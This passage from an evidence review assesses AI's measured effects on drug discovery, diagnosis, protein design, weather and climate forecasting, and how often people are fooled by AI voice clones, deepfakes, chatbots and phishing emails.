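The company Insilico Medicine used AI twice in developing rentosertib, first to choose a protein to block, called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. In *AI Meets IPF*, its developers write that Insilico's AI platforms have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a molecule for human testing to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That is the company's own figure, and it leaves out the human trials, which usually take much longer.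 (Scientists' own reports of time saved come later, with the surveys.)

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase 2a trial, an early study of safety and dose that also gives a first idea of whether a drug works. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main outcome was side effects, which occurred in 83% of patients taking 60 mg once a day and 71% of those on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

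The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after filling the lungs. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Any rise is striking because lung function normally only gets worse in this disease.

The result is also very uncertain, because only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo. A rough calculation from the two groups' confidence intervals puts the difference at about 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so chance could explain it. The 60 mg schedule was also the best of three, and the best of several small groups usually looks better than it is. The medical news outlet AJMC reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", and the researchers asked for longer trials with more patients from more countries.

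Insilico has announced plans for a phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators normally require. Even if the trial succeeds, rentosertib might not be widely used. Drug Discovery News points out that the two existing drugs are losing their patents and will become cheaper, which makes them hard to displace.

No AI-discovered drug has full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. That decision may provide little evidence about AI, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed rule on how much AI a drug needs to count as AI-discovered.

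Other candidates have failed, one in phase 1 and another in phase 2a. That is normal for new drugs. According to FDA figures quoted in the tracker, about 33% of drugs in phase 2 move on to phase 3, and 25–30% of those move on from phase 3. A typical drug entering phase 2 therefore has an 8–10% chance of getting through both. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished phase 3 for anyone to know whether they do better.

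The case for AI in drug development is thus still mostly about speed. A company that finds candidates faster can test more of them, and that would help patients even if the failure rate stayed the same. Insilico's tools are built for biology and chemistry and are of little use for impersonation or intrusion. (The misuse that drug researchers warned of in 2022, a search for poisons, is a separate risk.)

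### Diagnosis by general-purpose models

The evidence on diagnosis comes from testing general-purpose models on descriptions of patients, rather than specialised tools on patients themselves. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses off-the-shelf language models from various companies. It has them act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which question or test is worth paying for next.

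Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. In the main part, which used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases. Physicians did so in 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

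An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient and must ask for everything else. Another language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only the information requested. This is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam, which provides the useful facts at the start. In the preprint, MAI-DxO's panel raised the accuracy of the underlying models by 11 percentage points on average.

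The panel seems to have contributed less on ordinary cases. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports that the results depended strongly on the underlying model and that MAI-DxO brought limited gains in emergencies. If so, most of the 33-point lead over physicians on emergency cases came from general-purpose models, which anyone can use for helpful or harmful purposes.

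The Gatekeeper, a simulated patient, is easier to deal with than a real one because its answers are always clear. Real patients forget which pills they take, describe pain vaguely or play down how much they drink, and a doctor may learn more from how ill someone looks than from anything they say.

The hard cases also all involve something unusual, which is why the journal published them. Most people who see a doctor about a headache don't have a rare disease. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases could still frighten healthy people and send them for needless tests, and researchers can't measure how often that would happen from a set of cases that includes no healthy people.

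The comparison also disadvantaged the physicians, who were internists and generalists working alone. The technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. A fairer comparison for the 83% would be the score of a group of specialists, which nobody reported. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are closer to what generalists see.

Most importantly, the study treated no patients and "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes earlier than it otherwise would, doctors believe it and a treatment exists.

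In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, tested an AI model in experiments that included the records of real patients from the hospital's emergency department. In one case, a patient's symptoms puzzled doctors, and the AI correctly suspected that lupus had inflamed the heart. Across the experiments, it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

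*A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the model was OpenAI's o1-preview. That model came out in 2024, so current models would probably do better. But it saw the patients' records after they had already been treated, so the study can't show whether its advice would have helped them.

Hospitals are also unlikely to let a model diagnose alone, and giving doctors a good model does not necessarily improve their diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the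 physicians without it.

The physicians had access to the model's better answers but gained almost nothing from them. They had no special training in using the model, and some may have ignored it when it disagreed with them. With training and a newer model, the result might be different. But this null result is a good reason not to read Microsoft's 83% as a forecast of doctors' accuracy with the system.

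Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients. This should show how it performs with messy information and ordinary complaints. To find out whether the system's advice helps more patients recover, researchers would have to let it affect the care of some patients and not others, as MASAI did.

### Proteins that bind their targets

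The work furthest from patients takes place in test tubes. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body and blocking or changing what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to use a general-purpose model to design minibinders, which are small proteins that work this way.

GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes for the minibinders by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Specialised biology models then generated the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and selected candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of these candidates and found evidence that 35, or 10.9%, bound their targets. Because these were the most promising designs, the rate for everything GPT-6.2 produced would presumably be lower.

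The successes were also spread unevenly across the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the other four. Drug companies already sell antibodies against several of these proteins, so the experiment tested whether the model could design proteins that bind to a known target, not whether it could find a new target.

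凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the general-purpose model's 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool. The two experiments used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the general-purpose model's designs do better in the laboratory. The model did better at altering proteins that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 bound their target. In a computer benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8%, though no laboratory has yet tested those designs.

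Anthropic had run a similar experiment in August. Its Claude models designed minibinders for 16 targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, stresses that Claude chose and ran specialised design programs that biologists already use. Those programs may explain much of the higher success rate.

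Binding is an early step toward a treatment. A useful drug must also avoid binding to similar proteins, last long enough in the body, reach the right tissue and have the intended effect there. A minibinder can bind tightly to its target without changing what the target does, and the immune system may attack it as foreign. Researchers test for these problems in cells and animals, and most candidates never reach human trials. Combining the FDA figures above with the 70% of drugs that pass phase 1 gives a candidate that enters human trials a 6–7% chance of passing all three phases.

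So the 35 successes are evidence that a general-purpose model can do part of a biologist's job, but they are very weak evidence about any disease. They matter here because the same family of models is also strong at computer security. OpenAI reports that expert testers found that GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, could exploit zero-days in well-protected browsers. The released version refuses requests to write exploits.

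If users can get around those refusals, how much society would lose by withholding the model depends on how much biologists could do without it. Anthropic's experiment suggests they could do quite a lot, because the specialised design programs were openly available before Claude ran them, and a skilled biologist can run them by hand, though more slowly.

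## Weather and climate: forecasts scored against what happened

The evidence that AI improves weather forecasts is unusually good because forecasts can be checked quickly against what happened. Hurricane forecasters learn whether AI helped within days, once satellites and aircraft have recorded where the storm went, while medical researchers may wait years. However, the evidence is about the accuracy of forecasts rather than lives saved.

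*Weather* is the state of the atmosphere over hours or days, and *climate* is the pattern of weather over decades, such as how often a city has heatwaves. Claims that AI has transformed "climate modelling" often rest on results from forecasting next week's weather. Nobody can yet check a climate forecast for the 2060s.

### Equations and examples

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change. It repeats this in small time steps until it reaches the day being forecast, which takes hours on a supercomputer.

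A learned model finds patterns in past weather instead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built for hurricanes and trained on global weather records starting in 1979 and a database of past storms. The model takes two successive snapshots of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

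One such forecast takes about a minute on a specialised chip, so Google can produce 1,000 slightly different forecasts of the same storm, called an *ensemble*. If 300 of them predict hurricane winds in a town, the estimated chance of those winds is 30%.

AI weather models still depend on physics-based models. They are trained mostly on a *reanalysis*, a record in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between past observations. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of current conditions that a physics-based system assembles from the latest measurements. If a weather service shut down its conventional models to save money, the AI could lose that starting point.

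Meteorologists also can't trace an AI model's forecast back to a physical cause. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that he is uncomfortable not knowing why the model gets the right answer.

### How to score a hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours while a storm is active. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* how the agency scores its forecasts after each season. *Track error* is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. *Intensity error* is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed.

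Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the center also calculates *skill*, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of the baseline. For tracks, the baseline is a program that uses the behavior of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecasts had an average error of 53 nautical miles (99 km) and a skill of 72%, so the baseline's average error must have been about 190 nautical miles.

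To compare models fairly, the center scores them on the same forecasts of the same storms. It also uses versions that were ready in time for forecasters to see them.

Track error measured this way doesn't account for missed storms or false alarms. Alet and colleagues followed similar rules and counted a forecast only if the storm existed and every model in the comparison had predicted it. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for their paper objected that this favours cautious systems, which might miss many storms and do very well on the few they predict.

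### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

The paper appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The gain was about a day for a storm's path, strength and the extent of its winds. The company says this equals a decade of normal progress.

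Forecasters previously needed a coarse global model to predict a hurricane's path and a detailed local model to predict its strength. The new model predicts both using grid cells of 28 by 28 km, much larger than those in specialised hurricane models. Google DeepMind says it is an open question why this works so well.

The extra day is a lead over other models. The official forecast is harder to beat because the center's forecasters look at many models, know their usual errors and blend the best of them. The table compares the AI model with those official forecasts. The 2025 figures come from the center's own report, and the 2026 figures come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry.

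| Season and region | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | AI slightly better up to three days ahead | Official better at 12 hours and four days, otherwise about equal |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | AI better from two to five days ahead | Official among the best at every range; AI the best single model up to two days ahead |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | AI better, by up to 30% at five days | About equal |

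The impressive 30% figure comes from an unusual season. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), from the US weather and ocean agency, reports a record number of Pacific storms and only one Atlantic hurricane. That hurricane, Isaias, formed in October, so the figures to 6 September include no Atlantic hurricanes. Pacific storm paths may also be easier to predict. In 2025, the official five-day forecasts were off by an average of 100 nautical miles in the eastern Pacific and 162 in the Atlantic.

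The people who score the forecasts are not entirely independent either. James Franklin, the retired branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and so are Cangialosi and Martinez. But one of the paper's referees had separately tested the live forecasts and also found them better than existing models at predicting storm strength, including sudden strengthening.

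The forecasters see the AI model's output before they issue their own forecast, so the table isn't a contest between people and a machine. In 2026 the center also added the model to some of the blends they use. If the forecasters still do worse at five days, that is partly because they aim for more than a low average error. The center changes its forecasts gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy, because emergency managers can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

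For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, the AI model had the lowest average track error, but its predictions jumped around from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

The AI model correctly forecast from the start that Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first sent the storm toward Louisiana. But Meszaros reports that the AI model's forecast of the storm's strength was worse than the center's blend. Forecasters also have information that the model lacks. Dan Brown, a manager at the center, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

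### From accuracy to lives saved

Better forecasts should save lives, but the number saved is much harder to establish than track error. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, giving teams on the ground time to prepare. Slides from NOAA put the official forecast's track error four days before landfall at only 11 nautical miles, and rate the AI model's track forecasts as comparable or slightly better. Working out how many people the AI saved would require estimating what forecasters would have said without it and how Jamaicans would have responded.

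Alet and colleagues partly address this with a measure called relative economic value. If boarding up a shop costs $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of storm damage, the owner should act whenever the chance of a damaging storm is above 10% (1,000/10,000). The measure is the total that owners would save by following the forecast, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save them. It assumes that people receive the forecast, believe it and can afford the boards.

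### Where learned models have failed

One AI model's success is little evidence of how well others work. In 2025, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricane paths better than the centre's physics-based model did, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than guesses from historical averages. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of this weakness to the training data. The reanalysis is too coarse to show a hurricane's most violent winds, and a model trained to minimise its average error tends to smooth them out further. Google DeepMind avoided this problem by also training its model on the recorded strength of past storms.

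The European Centre now has a way to reduce this error. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes an adjustment to the model's output that cut the error to a third when the centre tested it on past data from the 2025 storms. So far the correction works only for single forecasts, not the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

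Conventional models still sometimes forecast better than AI. In February 2026, before New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade, a long-running US physics-based model consistently predicted a major hit, while AI systems were less certain (Bloomberg, *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard*, 2026). Many forecasters hesitated because the physics-based model had done badly in the past. One storm can't show which kind of model is better, but it is a reason to keep both.

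### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Poorer countries may gain the most from learned models, because they often can't afford the supercomputers that conventional models need. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues note in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) that one-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. Many learned models are free to download, including Google DeepMind's hurricane model since August. The earlier worry that a release can't be undone hardly applies to weather models, because they are of no use to fraudsters.

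In 2025, India's agriculture ministry used AI to tell 38 million farmers in 13 states when the monsoon was likely to reach them. Farmers who plant at the first rain may lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so they need to know when continuous rain will start where they live, preferably weeks ahead. The existing long-range forecast covered the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, which is a poor predictor of its arrival elsewhere.

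Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and one physics-based model against rain-gauge records. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' predictions for central India were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most matched the average or did worse.

The monsoon arrives only once a year, so a test on recent years has very few data points. The team therefore also tested the freely available models on the years 1965 to 1978, before the models' training data began.

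The historical average is a weak baseline, though, because it doesn't account for what a farmer can already see. If the rains usually come by mid-June and it is still dry on 26 June, the farmer knows they are late. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a statistical baseline that accounts for the rains not having come yet. For one region on 26 June, a fixed historical forecast gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the following week, and the updated one gives 42%.

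One of the AI models did worse on its own than this simple baseline, so sending out its raw predictions could have left some farmers worse informed than before. The ministry instead sent forecasts that combined two AI models with the baseline and gave the AI more weight at short range.

The team scored the blend with the *Brier score*, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the rains come and 0.49 if they don't. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's score was about 15% better than the updated baseline one week ahead. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks.

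The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled. Both AI models had predicted this on 20 May, including a dry period of almost three weeks across much of central India. The blended forecasts scored about 20% better than historical averages that year.

These scores show that the forecasts contained useful information, but not that farmers used it. Some farmers may not have read the text messages, and others may have had no money for different seed. Aitken and colleagues argue that the right test is whether farmers change their decisions, rather than whether they harvest more. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely might buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower yield. If the rains turn out well, that farmer harvests less than the neighbours but was still right to choose the safer seed. Randomised experiments have found that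 farmers change their planting when they get forecasts, so it is plausible that many did so in 2025. A survey comparing farmers who received the messages with similar farmers who did not would be much better evidence than the number of messages sent.

### Climate emulators

Climate models also solve physical equations, but they include the oceans and ice and have to simulate a century or more. They take so much computing time that scientists can explore only a few paths for future emissions. Scientists estimate the outcome of other paths with an *emulator*, which approximates the full model with much less computing. They fit it to the full model's results for several emission paths.

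Researchers can compare an emulator with past climate, but they can test its projections only against further runs of the full model. A perfect score would mean the emulator copies the model exactly, including the model's mistakes. Such a score is much weaker evidence than a hurricane forecast that came true.

The oldest emulators are very simple. *Pattern scaling* assumes that each place warms in proportion to the world as a whole:

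local warming = a × global warming

One simple method assumes that local climate changes in proportion to global warming. If a town warms 1.5 times as fast as the world in a full climate model, the method predicts 3°C of warming there when the world warms by 2°C. *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) compared a method of this kind with ClimaX, a deep-learning model with about 100 million parameters. On a standard benchmark, the simple method was more accurate for three of the four quantities, including temperature and rainfall.

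The simple method's win on rainfall was surprising, because rainfall does not rise neatly with temperature. Rainfall also varies a lot by chance from year to year and decade to decade. The benchmark averaged only three runs of the climate model for each emission path, so much of this random variation remained, and the flexible deep-learning models fitted it as if emissions had caused it. When the team averaged 50 runs instead, the simple method still won on temperature, but a deep-learning method won on rainfall. Deep learning can help with climate, but as with the monsoon, developers need enough data and a strong baseline to show it.

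Other emulators step through the weather like a forecasting model, but for decades. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. It reproduces the global temperature trend of the past 80 years, but its response is not entirely realistic when the researchers change carbon dioxide or sea temperature separately. Both rose together in the historical record, which makes it hard for a model to learn their separate effects.

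A warmer world will also produce weather that is absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) imitated this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing all hurricanes of Category 3 and above from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. The model still forecast ordinary weather about as well as before, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

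When the team removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some ability to forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. That is encouraging for forecasting severe hurricanes in places that have never had one, but less so for forecasting storms stronger than any on record. The good forecasts of Melissa, a Category 5 storm, don't contradict this result, because Google DeepMind's training data included earlier storms of that strength.

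These tests are from 2025, and newer emulators may pass them. Developers are also combining physical equations with machine learning. NeuralGCM, one of the two AI models in the monsoon blend, solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. Models like this might be more accurate in conditions unlike their training data, though the neural network could still fail there.

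### Energy use and claimed savings

AI weather forecasts need little energy. NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version. General-purpose AI models need far more energy, and the data centres that run them are a growing source of emissions.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates how much electricity data centres use and how much AI could reduce carbon dioxide emissions. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates larger reductions from electricity generation, meat and dairy, and cars.

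| Quantity | Estimate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2024 | 415 terawatt-hours, about 1.5% of the world total | Estimate of actual use |
| Emissions from that electricity | 180 million tonnes | Estimate of actual emissions |
| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | 300–500 million tonnes | Projection |
| Savings from AI in 2035 (Energy Agency) | 1,400 million tonnes | Projection that assumes wide adoption |
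| Savings from AI in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 3,200–5,400 million tonnes | Projection for three sectors |

The first two figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video, so AI accounts for only part of them. They are estimates, because many companies don't publish how much electricity they use. But they describe electricity that was actually used, so in principle anyone with access to the meters could check the total.

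To measure how much AI cuts emissions, a researcher has to know what emissions would have been without it. Projected savings also depend on what millions of people will choose to do. Up to 3,000 million tonnes of Stern and colleagues' total comes from meat and dairy, assuming AI helps companies make substitutes good enough for many people to switch. Much of the rest comes from getting more electricity out of wind and solar farms. The Energy Agency warns that nothing currently guarantees the wide adoption its figure assumes.

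Still, AI could offset its own emissions even if the savings fell well short of the projections. Stern and colleagues put the extra emissions from AI's electricity use at 400 to 1,600 million tonnes a year. Offsetting them would take only 7% of the projected savings in the best case, with the lowest emissions and the highest savings, and 50% in the worst. AI could therefore plausibly reduce emissions overall, but nobody has shown that it does so now.

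Even if AI reduced emissions overall, the data centres' emissions would still be avoidable. A grid operator can use AI to manage wind power whether a chatbot runs on gas or solar power, so governments can pursue the savings and still require cleaner electricity. In the United States, however, planned data centres will run largely on natural gas, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview cited by eNCA. Their emissions would add to the warming that makes hurricanes stronger and wetter.

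## Impersonation: experiments on whether people are deceived

Scam calls leave no complete record, so researchers test how convincing AI impersonation is by making fakes and counting how often people fall for them.

These experiments address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a fake seems human, whether it seems to be a particular person, and whether the target does what the impostor wants. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that noticing a recording is artificial is a different task from deciding whose voice it resembles. Whether people act on a request is a separate question, because they sometimes obey a caller they distrust or ignore one they believe.

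### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether cloned voices sound like the people they copy and whether they sound human. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. In the likeness test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of the pairs. The figure was 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

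Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real recordings. The clones were therefore more convincing as the voices of the people they copied than as human speech, although only this second group knew to listen for fakes.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. In one experiment, 50 British listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. Another 50 heard clones and real voices mixed with generic AI voices, which imitate no particular person. They judged 70% of clones, 72% of real voices and only 39% of generic voices to be human.

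These listeners probably did worse than Barrington's because of the clips they heard. Lavan's team used single sentences read aloud and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all of them, which took away some of the cues a listener might use. In Barrington's experiment, people did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

Studies before 2025 usually found that people could tell real speech from fake 70% to 80% of the time. Those studies used older speech software, and one had a single English speaker, so they are a poor guide to current cloning services. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared new results from 1,768 people with a baseline from 2021. Participants spotted about the same share of fakes as in 2021, but the share of real recordings they accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

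Müller concludes that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. That seems too generous to the listeners, because people who label speech fake more often should catch more fakes. These listeners didn't, so they had become somewhat worse at telling real speech from synthetic.

Most listeners in these studies had never met the speakers, but people can be deceived even by a clone of a voice they know. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a fake only 37% of the time.

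### Faces and video

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students rate 200 photographs of faces each, half of them AI-generated. The students did no better than chance at telling them apart, even though the image generator was already several years old. Detection software did better than people on the photographs but worse on videos.

The videos in that comparison were mostly older face swaps, in which software replaces one person's face with another's. Newer generators produce the whole scene. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed about 118 students silent five-second clips of people speaking. The students spotted 70% to 75% of the fakes from two older collections, but only 52.6% of those from seven recent generators. They recognized 76% of the real clips in the new collection as real.

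The paper misleadingly calls 52.6% "barely above chance". The students called 24% of the real clips fake, and someone guessing "fake" at that rate would catch 24% of the fakes, not half. A fairer measure is the average of the percentage of fakes spotted and the percentage of real clips accepted. Guessing would give an expected score of 50% on this measure, regardless of how often the person guessed "fake".

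| Experiment | Fakes spotted | Real recordings accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic speech, 2021 (Müller's baseline) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Synthetic speech, 2026 (Müller) | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Voice clones, cleaned clips (Lavan and colleagues, first test) | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Voice clones, cleaned clips (Lavan and colleagues, mixed test) | 30% | 72% | 51% |
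| Recent AI video (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 76% | 64% |

By this measure, people can still recognise many AI videos, but how many depends on the generator. The students spotted about 76% of the clips from one commercial product. They spotted 25% of the clips from one freely available model, which built each clip from the first frame of a real video. They mistook real videos for AI ones at about the same rate, so in effect they could not tell that model's clips from real ones.

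### Live conversation

A live conversation should be harder to fake than a recording because the listener can ask questions. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test 1,023 times, for up to five minutes each, with 284 participants recruited from a university and an online panel.

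Judges asked to pick the human from a pair chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They also chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so some judges were easy to fool. The result replaced weaker evidence from 2024, when GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time in an easier test that didn't pair it with a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) extends the result to Finnish, with judges right in 17 of 36 games.

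*IMPersona* (2025) tested whether AI can pass for a particular person, which a scammer posing as someone's sister has to do. In three-minute chats, 114 people talked with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. The best systems passed as the real person 44% of the time, and models given only written instructions passed 25% of the time.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system ten years of one author's private messages and tested its imitation of the author, with 20 of the author's friends and colleagues as judges. In ten rounds the AI competed against a human friend who was also imitating the author, and the judges preferred the AI in seven. In 20 rounds it competed against the author, and the judges correctly picked the author in 13. Both results are compatible with guessing. Coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about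 a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time.

The rules also helped the impostors, because judges had to stick to a set topic. They could not ask, for example, what they had given the author for a birthday, as a suspicious friend would in real life. The impostors had ten years of the author's messages to work from, and few criminals have that much from their target.

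AI has had more trouble passing as human in live speech than in text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems from 2025 and played the conversations to 397 judges. The systems were judged human between 7% and 31% of the time, while real people were judged human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm and emotion revealed that they were machines. Newer systems may do better.

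A fraudster can also do the talking while AI software changes their voice. The security company NCC Group used live voice cloning in authorised tests on real organisations, and TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* reports that staff gave up confidential information and carried out actions for the callers. This shows that the method can work on people who aren't expecting a test. Without a count of failed calls, or results from calls in an ordinary voice, we can't tell how often it works or how much the cloned voice contributed.

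No published experiment from 2026 seems to have tested whether people can tell if a caller on live video is real. A deepfake researcher predicted in Fortune (2025) that AI would soon generate entire video-call participants in real time. In 2026 BACS, the Swiss government's cybersecurity office, still described fake bosses in video meetings as rare.

### From belief to action

The best evidence on whether people act comes from phishing, because researchers can count clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email. (Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.)

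| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI only matched the experts, but using experts to reach a large audience would be far more expensive. This fits the 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues that AI would make tailored phishing cheap.

The models in that experiment are now old, but the newer studies measure opinions rather than clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages and said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, though they risked nothing by saying so. The most personalised messages scored about 8 points higher than the least personalised on a 100-point scale of convincingness, which is a modest gain.

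*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated tailored AI emails as more realistic and less suspicious than phishing emails collected by APWG, an anti-phishing group. The difference might come from the tailoring rather than the AI. The click rates support this, since emails that human experts had partly tailored did as well as the AI emails.

Even a click is only a step toward harm. The victim still has to enter a password or send money, and a bank may stop the payment. (Actual losses come later, with the complaint records.)

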